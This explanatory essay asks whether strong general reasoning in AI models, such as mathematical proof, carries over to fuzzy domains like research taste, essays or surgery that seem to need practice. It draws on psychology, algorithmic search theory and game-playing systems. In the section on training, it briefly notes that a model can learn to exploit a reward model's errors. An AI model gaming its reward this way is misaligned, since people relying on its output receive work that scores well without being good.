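# Whether General Reasoning Transfers to Domains That Require Learned Heuristics

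## What are general reasoning and learned heuristics?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. A model that can do this may still choose a poor research question when a scientist asks it what to study next. The best-known of these proofs, that of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, does not settle whether models can choose good questions. The problem had been famous since the nineteenth century, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts how an expert guided Claude through months of work on it.

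If reasoning is one general skill, a system that reasons very well about numbers should also reason well about experiments, companies and essays. But people who are good at choosing experiments or running companies seem to have learned how from years of cases, and it is unclear whether reasoning can replace that experience.

Whether general reasoning transfers affects what to expect from an AI system that is far above human level in mathematics. The system might be about as strong in every other domain, or its abilities might be uneven (often called "jagged"), far above human level in some domains and at or below it in others.

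### Two ways of getting an answer

*General reasoning* is a procedure for working out what is true or what to do from a description of the situation and a goal, without prior practice in the domain. For example, someone who has never played a certain board game can read the rules, look at the position and see that moving the red piece wins in two turns. They have had years of practice at reading and counting, but none of that practice had to come from this game.

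A *learned heuristic* is a rule that comes from many past cases and gives a good answer quickly, without deriving it. A baker, for example, can tell by pressing dough that it needs more water. The baker may be unable to put the rule into words, and it may fail with an unfamiliar flour, because a heuristic becomes less reliable the more a new case differs from the old ones. Exceptions can prevent some failures. In noughts and crosses, a player who follows the rule "take the centre square" can add "unless you have to block" for when the opponent is about to complete a row. But too many exceptions make the rule slow to apply, which removes the reason for using it.

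In practice, people use the two together all the time. A typical chess position has roughly thirty legal moves, so there are about 30⁴, or 810,000, possible sequences of two moves by each side. Nobody examines them all, and a strong player calculates only the two or three moves that feel worth attention. The calculation is reasoning, but the player uses a heuristic to choose what to calculate, and if the heuristic is bad, the player reasons carefully about the wrong moves. Research taste, which is skill at judging which questions, experiments or proposals are worth pursuing, may well be a heuristic of this kind.

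A heuristic can also be the stored result of earlier reasoning. A child works out seven times eight by adding eights, and a year later simply knows that it is 56. Not every heuristic starts this way (the baker may have learned by trial and error), but many do, so it is often impossible to tell from a correct answer which process produced it. Researchers can test for the difference by changing the problem so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, but this test is imprecise. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, featured in the Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

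A *consequentialist system* chooses actions by predicting their outcomes and comparing those outcomes with a goal, and its predictions can draw on both general reasoning and learned heuristics. A satellite navigation device, for example, estimates the arrival time on each of several routes and picks the route with the earliest. It calculates the total for a route by adding up the times along it, but its estimate for crossing a bridge at five o'clock comes from records of past traffic. A simple thermostat is not a consequentialist system, because it turns the heating on below 19 degrees without predicting anything. A consequentialist system can have any goal, and the term does not refer to consequentialism in ethics, the theory that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences.

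### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

In 1943, the psychologist Raymond Cattell published a related distinction between fluid and crystallized ability. He defined fluid ability as a purely general ability to perceive relations between things, new or old, and thought it grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability, in his account, consists of habits of discrimination in a particular field that a person first formed using fluid ability but now applies without fresh insight, as in the earlier example of the child and the times table. Cattell thought that adults' best performance comes from crystallized ability.

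The idea probably came partly from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, examined the two men's correspondence and concludes that Cattell adopted Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B" and renamed them. Hebb had come to the subject by studying brain injury. One patient, eight years after surgeons had removed the right temporal lobe, scored one and a half standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on nonverbal tests, one of which the patient failed completely. Hebb argued that a child's abilities mature at about the same rate, so a single level of intelligence is a useful summary of them, but that injury can damage some abilities and spare others. If that is right, human abilities tend to go together partly because of how people grow up, and a machine that acquired its abilities differently might not show the same pattern.

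Cattell later developed the idea that crystallized ability comes from past reasoning into investment theory, which holds that people build crystallized ability by using fluid ability to learn. Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart. Pupils with higher fluid scores at the start did not make significantly larger crystallized gains. Most earlier long-term studies of this link found a positive effect and one found a negative effect, but Scherrer and colleagues judge the long-term evidence for investment theory and its successors to be largely inconclusive. A year is short, so the null result is only weak evidence against the theory, but the theory is not established.

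Crystallized and fluid intelligence also correspond only loosely to learned heuristics and general reasoning. Tests of crystallized intelligence mostly measure factual knowledge, and the baker's feel for dough is not a fact that could be written down on a test. Fluid intelligence is a trait that varies between people, whereas general reasoning, as defined above, is a procedure. But the distinction between working a problem out from scratch and drawing on what one has already learned still applies.

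### Transfer

*Transfer* is improvement in one domain caused by learning in another. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, call it near transfer when the domains are closely related, as when studying algebra helps with geometry, and far transfer when they are only loosely related, as when studying algebra helps with Chinese. They consider most cases easy to classify, though some are ambiguous. For example, in the "2-back" memory task, a person watches a stream of items and reports whether each one matches the item two places earlier. If practicing this task makes someone better at the 3-back version, the improvement is near transfer, whereas a resulting increase in their IQ score would be far transfer.

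*A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of cognitive psychology in education, describes Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy of transfer distance, in which the new situation can differ from the old in its field of knowledge, physical setting, timing, purpose, social setting or modality (speech instead of writing, for example). A pupil who can do percentages in class but gets them wrong in a shop has failed to transfer the skill, even though both tasks are arithmetic. With language models, distance is harder to judge by appearance, because a proof and a computer program look quite different but may require much the same steps.

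The word "caused" in the definition matters because someone can be good at both chess and mathematics without any transfer between them. They may have practised both, or may have been quick at everything from the start. Showing transfer requires training a learner in one domain, measuring its performance in another, and comparing the result with that of a similar learner who had no such training.

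A convenient measure is the *transfer ratio*:

transfer ratio = (gain on a task from training elsewhere) / (gain on that task from training on that kind of task directly)

Suppose that a hundred hours of Spanish raise a student's score on an Italian test by 6 points, and that a hundred hours of Italian would have raised it by 20. The ratio is 6/20, or 0.3. A ratio near 1 would mean that studying Spanish helps about as much as studying Italian. A ratio near 0 would mean that it hardly helps, and a negative ratio would mean that it lowers the score, perhaps because the student now puts Spanish endings on Italian verbs.

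### Checking and practice

A *verifiable task* is one whose result someone can check easily and reliably, such as a proof, a sudoku or a program with tests. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking a result can be easier than, as hard as, or harder than producing it. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in but a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Proposing that people eat only bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether that diet is good for them takes years. Preparation can also change how easy a task is to check. Reading a stranger's program for errors is tedious, but once somebody has written thorough tests, anyone can run them.

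A *fuzzy task* is a task with no agreed, cheap test of success, such as writing a good wedding speech or choosing a research direction. Fuzziness comes in degrees. The essay *benchmarking real work* gives two sources of it, an unclear goal and a clear goal whose achievement is hard to check. With the speech, the goal is mostly what is unclear, since the guests will not agree on what makes a speech good. A question about diet, by contrast, can have a definite answer that is very expensive to obtain. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to this two-way split and likens it to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader of that post replied that tasks which are merely expensive to check will probably be automated much sooner than other hard-to-check tasks. That seems right, since more money can make those checks possible but can't settle a disagreement about what counts as success.

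Fuzzy tasks are hard to grade, so they are seldom included in benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks that developers use to compare models. *benchmarking real work* argues that benchmarks may therefore overestimate how well models do long pieces of real work.

People often confuse whether success at a task is easy to check with whether success requires practice. Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability*, for example, explains a verifiable task as one that an AI system can "practice", meaning that it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. This explains well when practice is possible but leaves open whether it is necessary. The table gives one example for each combination of these two properties.

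| | Reasoning from a description can be enough | Success requires practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Success is easy to check** | Proving a theorem from stated axioms | Driving a test route without a fault |
| **Success is hard to check** | Deciding whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced | Writing a good essay |

Each of these placements is open to dispute. Mathematicians rely on experience when they look for a proof, but the proof itself follows from the axioms, and a newcomer who derives it has succeeded completely. Studying the manual, however thoroughly, is not enough to teach a learner to drive a route, though an examiner in the passenger seat can immediately judge how well the learner drove. Essay writing seems to take practice because the writer has to anticipate how readers will react, and a description of the topic does not include that information.

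The puzzle about the ship is the hardest to defend. The case for it is that the description contains all the relevant facts and philosophers have never had an answer key, so nobody can have learned to solve such puzzles from repeated feedback. Any progress would have to come mostly from reasoning. However, philosophy students do seem to improve with training. They may be getting better at philosophy, or they may be learning what their teachers find convincing.

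Whether a task requires learned heuristics is a separate question from whether its results are easy to check, and confusing the two makes the evidence hard to interpret. Suppose a model proves theorems brilliantly but writes dull essays. The essays may be dull because nobody could check them easily during training, or because good essays require a kind of practice that reasoning can't replace. We can't tell which by comparing proofs with essays, since they differ in both respects. It would be better to compare proving with driving, which are both easy to check, or essays with a reasoning task that is also hard to score. But evidence from the second comparison will always be limited, because both tasks are hard to score.

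### How language models learn

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. To predict well it has to pick up grammar, facts and a good deal of how people argue, and it ends up with a vast stock of patterns from other people's cases. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check. For example, the model tries a mathematics problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training reinforces whatever led to the accepted answers. Where no automatic check exists, developers can use a *reward model*, a second model that learns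 from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people prefer. Its predictions serve as the score. A reward model can score a wedding speech, but the score is only an estimate of what people would like, and the model in training can learn to exploit its errors.

Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Verifiability has five parts: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked as better or worse instead of merely right or wrong. When all five hold, the model gets many informative corrections in a short time. "Proportional" is surely too exact, since Wei measures neither quantity, but the mechanism is plausible. Wei expects it to leave AI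 much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others.

The law covers tasks on which developers can train a model directly. For other tasks, Karpathy sees two possibilities. The model can imitate human examples, which he considers a weaker method, or, "fingers crossed", the ability can emerge by generalization from what the model learned elsewhere. This generalization is called transfer, and how much of it to expect depends on whether a model that practises on proofs and programs learns how to reason or only how to write proofs and programs.

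## Why might reasoning that works in one domain work in every domain?

Some ways of reasoning seem to apply across subjects. Someone who has lost their keys can rule out every room they haven't entered since last using the keys, and a mathematician can rule out cases in much the same way. If practice on proofs teaches a model to rule things out and to notice when two claims conflict, the model should also get better at working out why a boiler has stopped.

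Thane Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, makes a much stronger claim. Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is a single ability, which a system either has or lacks, and that a system which has it can use it on anything. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some abilities are all or nothing. A set of rules for manipulating data is *Turing-complete* if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A set of rules that falls just short of this can't.
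2. Some abilities may have only one correct form. A few simple requirements for consistent reasoning under uncertainty lead to the standard rules of probability, so anything that reasons correctly from incomplete information has to follow those rules.
3. Human thought seems to be universal in a similar way. People can model any mathematical object, and they cope with complicated ones by abstraction, as when an economist treats a mass of traders as one market. Memory and speed still limit them, but pen and paper help with that.
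4. If mathematics can describe everything in the world, then people can in principle understand any system and solve problems in any environment.
5. Any very capable system would need the same ability. The world is too large to fit inside its mind, so it has to use simplified descriptions, and it can't know in advance what sort of description the next problem will require.
6. General intelligence acts as a "heuristics generator". In an unfamiliar environment, it quickly arrives at guidelines for doing well there, without much trial and error.

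Ruthenis concludes that a system could not be generally intelligent in mathematics alone. Objects in different branches of mathematics behave so differently that a system able to invent a new branch would already have what it needs to learn about anything else (and, Ruthenis believes, to pursue goals).

Even if steps 1 to 5 are all true, they establish only that a good enough reasoner could eventually understand any domain. Competence without practice depends on step 6, especially on the word "quickly". Ruthenis offers the heuristics generator as one of several ways to picture general intelligence, and nothing in the earlier steps implies that it would be fast. The reasoner would also need the relevant facts, as Ruthenis accepts for engineering, where a system must have knowledge of the physical world as well as the ability to acquire it.

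Ruthenis also allows that a system may need time to "grow into" its intelligence. People with modern-sized brains hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built civilizations, and the general part of an AI system might at first have little computing power or usually give way to heuristics. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. A model that proves theorems but writes dull essays might lack general intelligence, or it might have it and seldom use it. Ruthenis thought the language models of 2023 lacked it entirely, partly because they had produced no scientific breakthroughs.

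One reader of the essay objected that Turing-completeness is a very low bar. Rule 110, for example, is a row of on-or-off cells in which each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. It is Turing-complete, so it could in principle play chess, but it would be impractically slow. If the threshold for intelligence is similarly low, the reader suggested, simple neural networks may have passed it by about 1995 without becoming clever.

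Ruthenis replied that if human reasoning were not truly general, people would find the world much harder to understand. Octopuses, for instance, would often succeed by doing things that no human could explain. Ruthenis claimed that people can always work out why an animal's behaviour succeeds, which seems too strong. But even if it is right, explaining a skill is different from having it. A biologist who understands how an octopus hunts can't hunt like one, and probably needed years of watching octopuses to understand it.

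### A search that solves any checkable problem

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Leonid Levin precisely described a method that works everywhere, at least for problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) introduces it with a simpler case. If someone has two programs for solving a puzzle and doesn't know which is faster, they can run both side by side, each at half speed, and have the answer in at most twice the time the faster program needs.

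Levin's universal search does the same with every possible program. There are infinitely many, so they can't all get equal shares of the time. A program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long gets a share of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), so a 3-bit program gets one eighth of the time and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. The shares never add up to more than 1, because the search uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another. When a program stops and gives an answer, the search checks the answer and carries on if it is wrong.

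*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) sets this out as a series of rounds. In a round with a budget of *t* steps, each program runs for at most *t* × 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) steps, and the next round has a larger budget. A program that needs *T* steps therefore finishes when the budget reaches 2^ℓ(*p*) × *T*, which gives the bound:

search time ≤ about 2^ℓ(*p*) × (running time of *p*)

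The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, including the best one. The search requires no knowledge of the domain or practice in it, so universal problem-solving is possible in principle wherever answers are easy to check.

In practice, the factor 2^ℓ(*p*) makes the method far too slow to use. For a program of 100 bits, about as much information as twelve characters of text, the factor is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If the program runs in a millionth of a second, the search takes about 1.3 × 10^24 seconds to find the answer, unless another program produces it sooner. That is about 40 quadrillion years, or roughly three million times the age of the universe. Each additional bit doubles the search time, and most useful programs are far longer than 100 bits.

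Hutter later found an algorithm that reduces the factor to 5 for problems where a solution's correctness and computing time can be formally proved. But Hutter notes that this algorithm needs an even larger fixed amount of computation before the smaller factor helps. Levin's search also depends on checking answers quickly. Each candidate for a healthy diet would take years to test, and a search for a good wedding speech would have no test to determine when to stop.

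### What experience adds

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, connect universal search with learning. They start from an observation by Ray Solomonoff, another founder of the field, that people who have already solved related problems can reuse parts of the old solutions. With those parts available, the new solution takes fewer bits to specify, and the search is shorter. Achille and Soatto prove that the greatest possible speed-up from past data is given by

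log(speed-up) = I(*h* : *D*)

where *h* is the solution, *D* is the data, and I(*h* : *D*) is the information they share, which is roughly the number of bits that the data save in describing the solution.

If the logarithm is to base 2, each shared bit halves the search time. If experience supplies 80 of the 100 bits in the earlier example, the remaining factor is 2^20, or about a million, and the search takes about one second instead of 40 quadrillion years.

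Any general reasoner that works at a useful speed therefore depends heavily on what it has already learned, though not necessarily in the same domain. Under the formula, any data that share structure with the solution help, so if proofs and business plans have a lot in common, experience with proofs will make it faster to find a good business plan. The theorem doesn't determine how much any two domains have in common. It also applies only to tasks whose solutions can be reliably checked, and business plans can't be.

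Achille and Soatto warn that a model with enough computing power could solve problems by brute force, without learning any strategy that would help elsewhere. They recommend measuring how often a model succeeds per unit of time or computation. By this standard, a proof that took an enormous search is weaker evidence of general reasoning than the same proof found quickly.

### How much do domains have in common?

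According to one well-known argument, different domains need not have anything in common. François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning software Keras, wrote in an essay that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and cited the "no free lunch" theorem as proof. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the theorem that David Wolpert proved in 1996. It concerns programs that learn from examples to sort things into two classes. Averaged over all possible problems of this kind, every such program gets exactly 50% of new cases right, the same as guessing.

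After a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, most people would bet on heads for the next flip. Someone who considers every sequence of 1,001 flips equally likely has to treat that flip as even odds, because exactly one sequence follows the thousand heads with another head and exactly one follows them with a tail. The same is true for a run of any length.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The real world doesn't produce all sequences equally often, Yudkowsky argued, and in the real world some methods of prediction are more general than others. One example is Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

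(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 5/6 for another head. The rule works for a coin with any fixed bias, and with a fair coin its estimate soon settles near 50%. A person reasons more generally and will notice that HTTHTTHTT repeats, where Laplace's rule would only give a probability of about a third for heads. Solomonoff induction is the most general of the three. It considers every program that could have produced the sequence and gives more weight to shorter ones. It would detect any pattern that a short enough program can generate, but no real computer can run it.

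This seems a good answer to Chollet. The theorem averages over possible worlds that are almost all noise, and nobody needs a system that works in those.

But Yudkowsky's example also shows that a general method can be slower than a specialized one. If a coin happens to land heads 73% of the time, a predictor that always assumes 73% is right from the first flip. Laplace's rule can learn the bias of any coin, but only by observing flips. It starts at 50% and needs a couple of hundred flips to get close to 73%. Yudkowsky thinks the delay hardly matters unless the first few flips are very important. A surgeon's first few operations are very important, so a similar delay would matter in surgery.

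Goldblum and colleagues provide evidence that real data have structure. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. The chance that random data can be compressed by *k* bits is at most 2^(1−*k*), which is about one in a million for 21 bits, yet real datasets compress by far more than 21 bits. The researchers also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained a type of neural network designed for photographs on them. The networks learned to make useful predictions, although the images had no spatial structure.

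However, each network learned from examples of its new task. The experiment shows that one learning method can succeed in many domains if it gets data from each, but not that learning from photographs helps a system predict airline delays. The case for competence without practice needs evidence closer to that kind of transfer.

### Deep and shallow patterns

In written discussions with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021, Yudkowsky argued that very different hard tasks often require the same deep problem-solving patterns, and that a system that learns such a pattern for one task is close to being able to do the others. He compared this to a system that has learned to drive red cars and can therefore drive blue ones, whether or not its developers wanted that.

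The pattern shared across domains is roughly a search for something that will lead to a high-scoring result. Proving a theorem and designing a car both involve this search. Mathematicians, for example, look for smaller results that would help them prove the theorem. Yudkowsky pointed out that the human brain has a region for vision but none for car design. People can still design cars using abilities that evolved for things like chipping stone tools and dealing with other people, which hints that such shared patterns exist.

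A shallow pattern, by contrast, works only on cases close to the ones it came from. Yudkowsky described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a great mass of memorized shallow patterns. He and Ngo agreed that a rough test for shallowness is to give a system a problem slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. A model that could multiply 27 by 18 but couldn't find the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle would have supported Yudkowsky's argument. He conceded, however, that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, had shown these two abilities to be very close together.

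The comparison with cars assumes much of what Yudkowsky needs to prove. Colour makes no difference to driving, so the skill transfers. Mathematics and management might differ like a red car and a blue car, or they might differ like a car and a sailing boat, where a good driver's ability to steer and plan a route helps but isn't enough to sail the boat. Yudkowsky answered that people who don't know what proving theorems involves will tend to underestimate how much it shares with other skills. Ngo replied that the same ignorance can also lead people to mistake separate abilities for a single one. Yudkowsky agreed, since someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect any creature that can see to be able to hear.

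Ngo himself thought there is a continuum between memorizing patterns and general intelligence. To memorize more patterns, a system has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of that world. Ngo doubted that human evolution included a sudden switch to a new kind of thinking, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and the two lineages separated fairly recently. The gap in achievement could instead come from several small adaptations and from culture, which let people build on what earlier generations had learned.

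Yudkowsky accepted that such a continuum may exist but thought a particular design could still get stuck partway along it, as older designs had before the transformer, the type of neural network that GPT-3 uses. Ngo admitted that his own position had been closer to Yudkowsky's before the GPT models succeeded, so the theory partly explains a result he already knew. Still, the continuum fits the later progress of language models better than a sharp threshold does. If the theory is right, transfer would increase gradually and reach some domains long before others, with no single point at which reasoning starts to transfer everywhere.

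The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is compatible with both sides of this disagreement. Yudkowsky expected deep patterns to connect most hard tasks, but he thought mathematics might be an exception, because a fairly shallow system might prove a famous conjecture by combining a huge memory with a very deep search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wrote that he was "pretty fine" with the idea that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis before it could end the world. Strong results in a domain where search is much less useful would be better evidence of deep patterns.

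### Evidence from people

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists believed that training in one field did not improve people's reasoning about unrelated matters. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) challenged this view by testing graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan. The study compared first-year students with third-year students, then retested many of the first-years two years later.

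Many of the questions were about everyday life. In one, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by saying that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office, and the student must choose the fact that most weakens this defence. The right answer is that crime fell by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby. A student can work this out from the description, without any experience of policing.

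The retest included 77 law students, 87 medical students, 24 psychologists and 18 chemists. The psychologists had become much better at questions about statistics and research methods, and the medical students had also improved substantially, but the law students and chemists showed no significant gain. On problems about if-then rules, the law students, psychologists and medical students all improved, but the chemists did not. Familiarity with the test is unlikely to explain the gains, because separate groups of medical and law students who took it twice without two years of study in between did no better the second time.

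Lehman and colleagues then compared first- and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles. These were the average scores on statistics and methods, after an adjustment for differences in admission test results:

| Field of study | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, social-science branches | 40.5% | 64.2% |
| Psychology, natural-science branches | 47.4% | 36.1% |
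| Chemistry | 29.0% | 33.8% |

Only the increase in the first row is statistically significant. The groups were small (17 first-years and 15 third-years in the first row, and fewer than ten in each year in the second), so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern matches the one at Michigan.

This is real transfer to quite distant topics, since psychology courses don't teach students about police chiefs. But it doesn't look like a general improvement in reasoning. Chemistry is surely as demanding as psychology, so if hard study strengthened reasoning as a whole, the chemistry students should have improved too. Lehman and colleagues conclude that students got better at using the kinds of rules their field had taught them. Psychology and medicine constantly deal with uncertain evidence and misleading comparisons, and law deals with permissions and obligations. Early chemistry courses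 cover little of any of these.

Earlier experiments support a similar conclusion. Brief training in statistics, with examples from one domain, improved people's reasoning in quite different domains as much as in the original one. A whole course in logic did not improve performance on a standard puzzle about if-then rules, but brief instruction in how obligations work did. By analogy, practice on proofs might make a language model better at strict deduction in every domain but no better at judging a small sample.

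Employment researchers have studied whether people who do well on tests of general cognitive ability also do well at work. These tests contain puzzles that have little to do with most jobs. The review article *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) concluded that general mental ability predicts performance within an occupation better than any other trait does, and better than job experience. The standard estimate of the correlation was 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

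That estimate has fallen considerably. Employers tend to hire people with high scores, so scores vary less among the workers researchers can study than among applicants, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Researchers adjust their figures upwards to compensate. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that earlier analyses had systematically adjusted too much, and their own estimate for cognitive ability was 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) then combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before adjustment and 0.22 after it.

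The revision is controversial. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) restated the case for the lower figures, while *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defended the older corrections and denied that the true correlation is much lower than people had thought. Squaring the correlations makes the size of the disagreement clearer, because it gives the share of the variation in performance that goes along with variation in test scores. That share is 26% for a correlation of 0.51, about 10% for 0.31 and about 5% for 0.22.

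Even the lowest estimate of the correlation is above zero across a wide range of jobs, so whatever the tests measure seems broadly useful. But the correlation doesn't measure transfer, because nobody raised the workers' ability to see whether their work improved. It also doesn't show what ability can do without practice, since the workers were already doing the job. And a superhuman reasoner might differ from all humans much more than they differ from one another, so a modest correlation among people doesn't rule out a large effect from that bigger difference.

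### A general algorithm or general data?

People might be versatile because they have a general learning algorithm that can make sense of almost any data. Or they might have a more ordinary algorithm but learn from unusually general data, since each person grows up with language, schooling and the discoveries of earlier generations. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from what people have achieved.

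Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet mentions that humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon, an environment for which evolution never prepared them. Supporters of the data explanation answer that the United States didn't get there by reasoning from scratch, because it recruited German engineers who had already spent years building rockets, and put them in charge.

Chollet's essay supported the data explanation with the case of children who grow up without human company and, according to Chollet, never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that a child's visual system also fails to develop properly without light, but light doesn't contain the instructions for seeing. Human children have almost always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could manage without them. This reply is fair, but it shows only that a mind could need less culture, not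 that such a mind exists or that anyone knows how to build one.

Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached a superhuman level at the board game Go in three days without studying any human games. It is a strong counterexample to the idea that a system has to inherit its skill from people. But AlphaGo Zero still learned from experience, which it generated by playing against itself for those three days and using the rules of Go to determine immediately who had won each game. A system can learn this way only where practice takes few resources and the result is clear.

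The data explanation fits language models at least as well as the algorithm explanation, because their training data include a large part of everything people have written. A model could learn to do a great many things well from that text without having a universal method of reasoning. It would then be weak in domains where the important experience, such as a baker's feel for dough, was never written down.

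## Why might some domains still require practice?

People who practise a skill usually get much better at it and only slightly better, if at all, at anything else. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other shapes and sizes. Only part of the improvement carried over, and they concluded that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two share specific elements. More than a century later, Gobet and Sala used meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, to assess programmes that try to improve thinking in general, such as memory exercises and chess lessons. They concluded that the average effect on tasks unlike those practised, known as far transfer, is zero.

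The Michigan psychology students are less of an exception than they seem, because the rules about evidence they had learned apply as directly to crime figures as to laboratory results.

Chess masters have a skill that does not transfer beyond the domain where they learned it. William Chase and Herbert Simon found in 1973 that a master who looks at a position from a real game for five seconds can put most of the pieces back from memory, while a beginner can place only a few. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly better than the beginner. The master's advantage therefore came from knowing many patterns that occur in real games, not from a better general memory. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites Chase and Simon's estimate that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 of these patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn.

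A good reasoner might still need learned heuristics for any of four reasons. There may be too many possibilities to calculate, the important facts may not follow from the description of the problem, results may come too slowly or be too noisy to learn from, or people may disagree about what counts as success.

### Too many possibilities to calculate

Suppose a game offers 35 legal moves at every turn and a player wants to look eight moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. The player would have to examine 35⁸, or about 2.3 × 10¹², sequences of moves. A computer that examines a million sequences a second would need 26 days to choose one move. If the player has a learned sense of which three moves deserve attention at each turn, only 3⁸, or 6,561, sequences remain, and the same computer finishes in less than a hundredth of a second.

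The player can miss the best line, because they never examine lines that the heuristic rules out. If the heuristic keeps the best move 95% of the time at each turn, and its mistakes are independent, the best line survives all eight turns only about two times in three.

Strong human chess players seem to work this way. Kahneman and Klein describe research by Adriaan de Groot, who found that grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often did not consider the best moves.

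Klein and two colleagues found something similar in commanders of firefighting crews. Most commanders thought of only one plan, though the researchers had expected them to save time by comparing two. The commander imagined carrying out the plan, changed it if something went wrong, and went on to the next most plausible plan only if no change would fix it. Commanders drew the plan from more than a decade of experience fighting fires and used reasoning to check it, so a commander who could reason but lacked that experience would have had no good plan to check.

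In people, it is hard to separate the contributions of heuristics and calculation. With AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind (2017) announced in October, the engineers could switch the calculation off. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. During a game, the program also runs a search. Each step follows promising moves to a position the search has not yet examined, gets the network's estimate for that position, and uses the estimate to update the record of how good the earlier moves were.

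Training turns the results of this search into heuristics:

1. The program plays against itself and runs a search in every position. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone would have picked.
2. Training adjusts the network so that it proposes the moves the search chose and predicts who won the game.
3. The improved network makes the next round of searches better, and the cycle repeats.

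With practice, people can come to know at once what they previously had to work out, as a child does with seven times eight. After 40 days of training and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. Even without looking ahead, the network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the search-based program that beat the European champion in 2015, which had a rating of 3,144.

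The search added 2,130 points, but it relied on the network at every step, so the gain doesn't show that calculation matters far more than heuristics. In an earlier three-day run, AlphaGo Zero took about 1,600 search steps per move. An empty Go board has 361 intersections, so there are about 130,000 ways to play just the first move and the reply. Without a sense of which moves matter, 1,600 steps would cover only a small fraction of these.

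AlphaGo Zero also learned some things in a different order from humans. A "ladder" in Go is a sequence of captures that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn about ladders early, probably because anyone who knows the rules can follow one step by step, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training. Practice is evidently not always the quickest way to learn something that a little reasoning would show.

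Later game systems needed less search to reach the same strength. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a chess tournament that included AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, a later program that builds on AlphaZero. Each took part in three forms:

| | Plays the move its network rates most likely | Plays the move that leads to the position its network rates best | Uses 400 steps of search |
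|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaZero** | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| **Leela Chess Zero** | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

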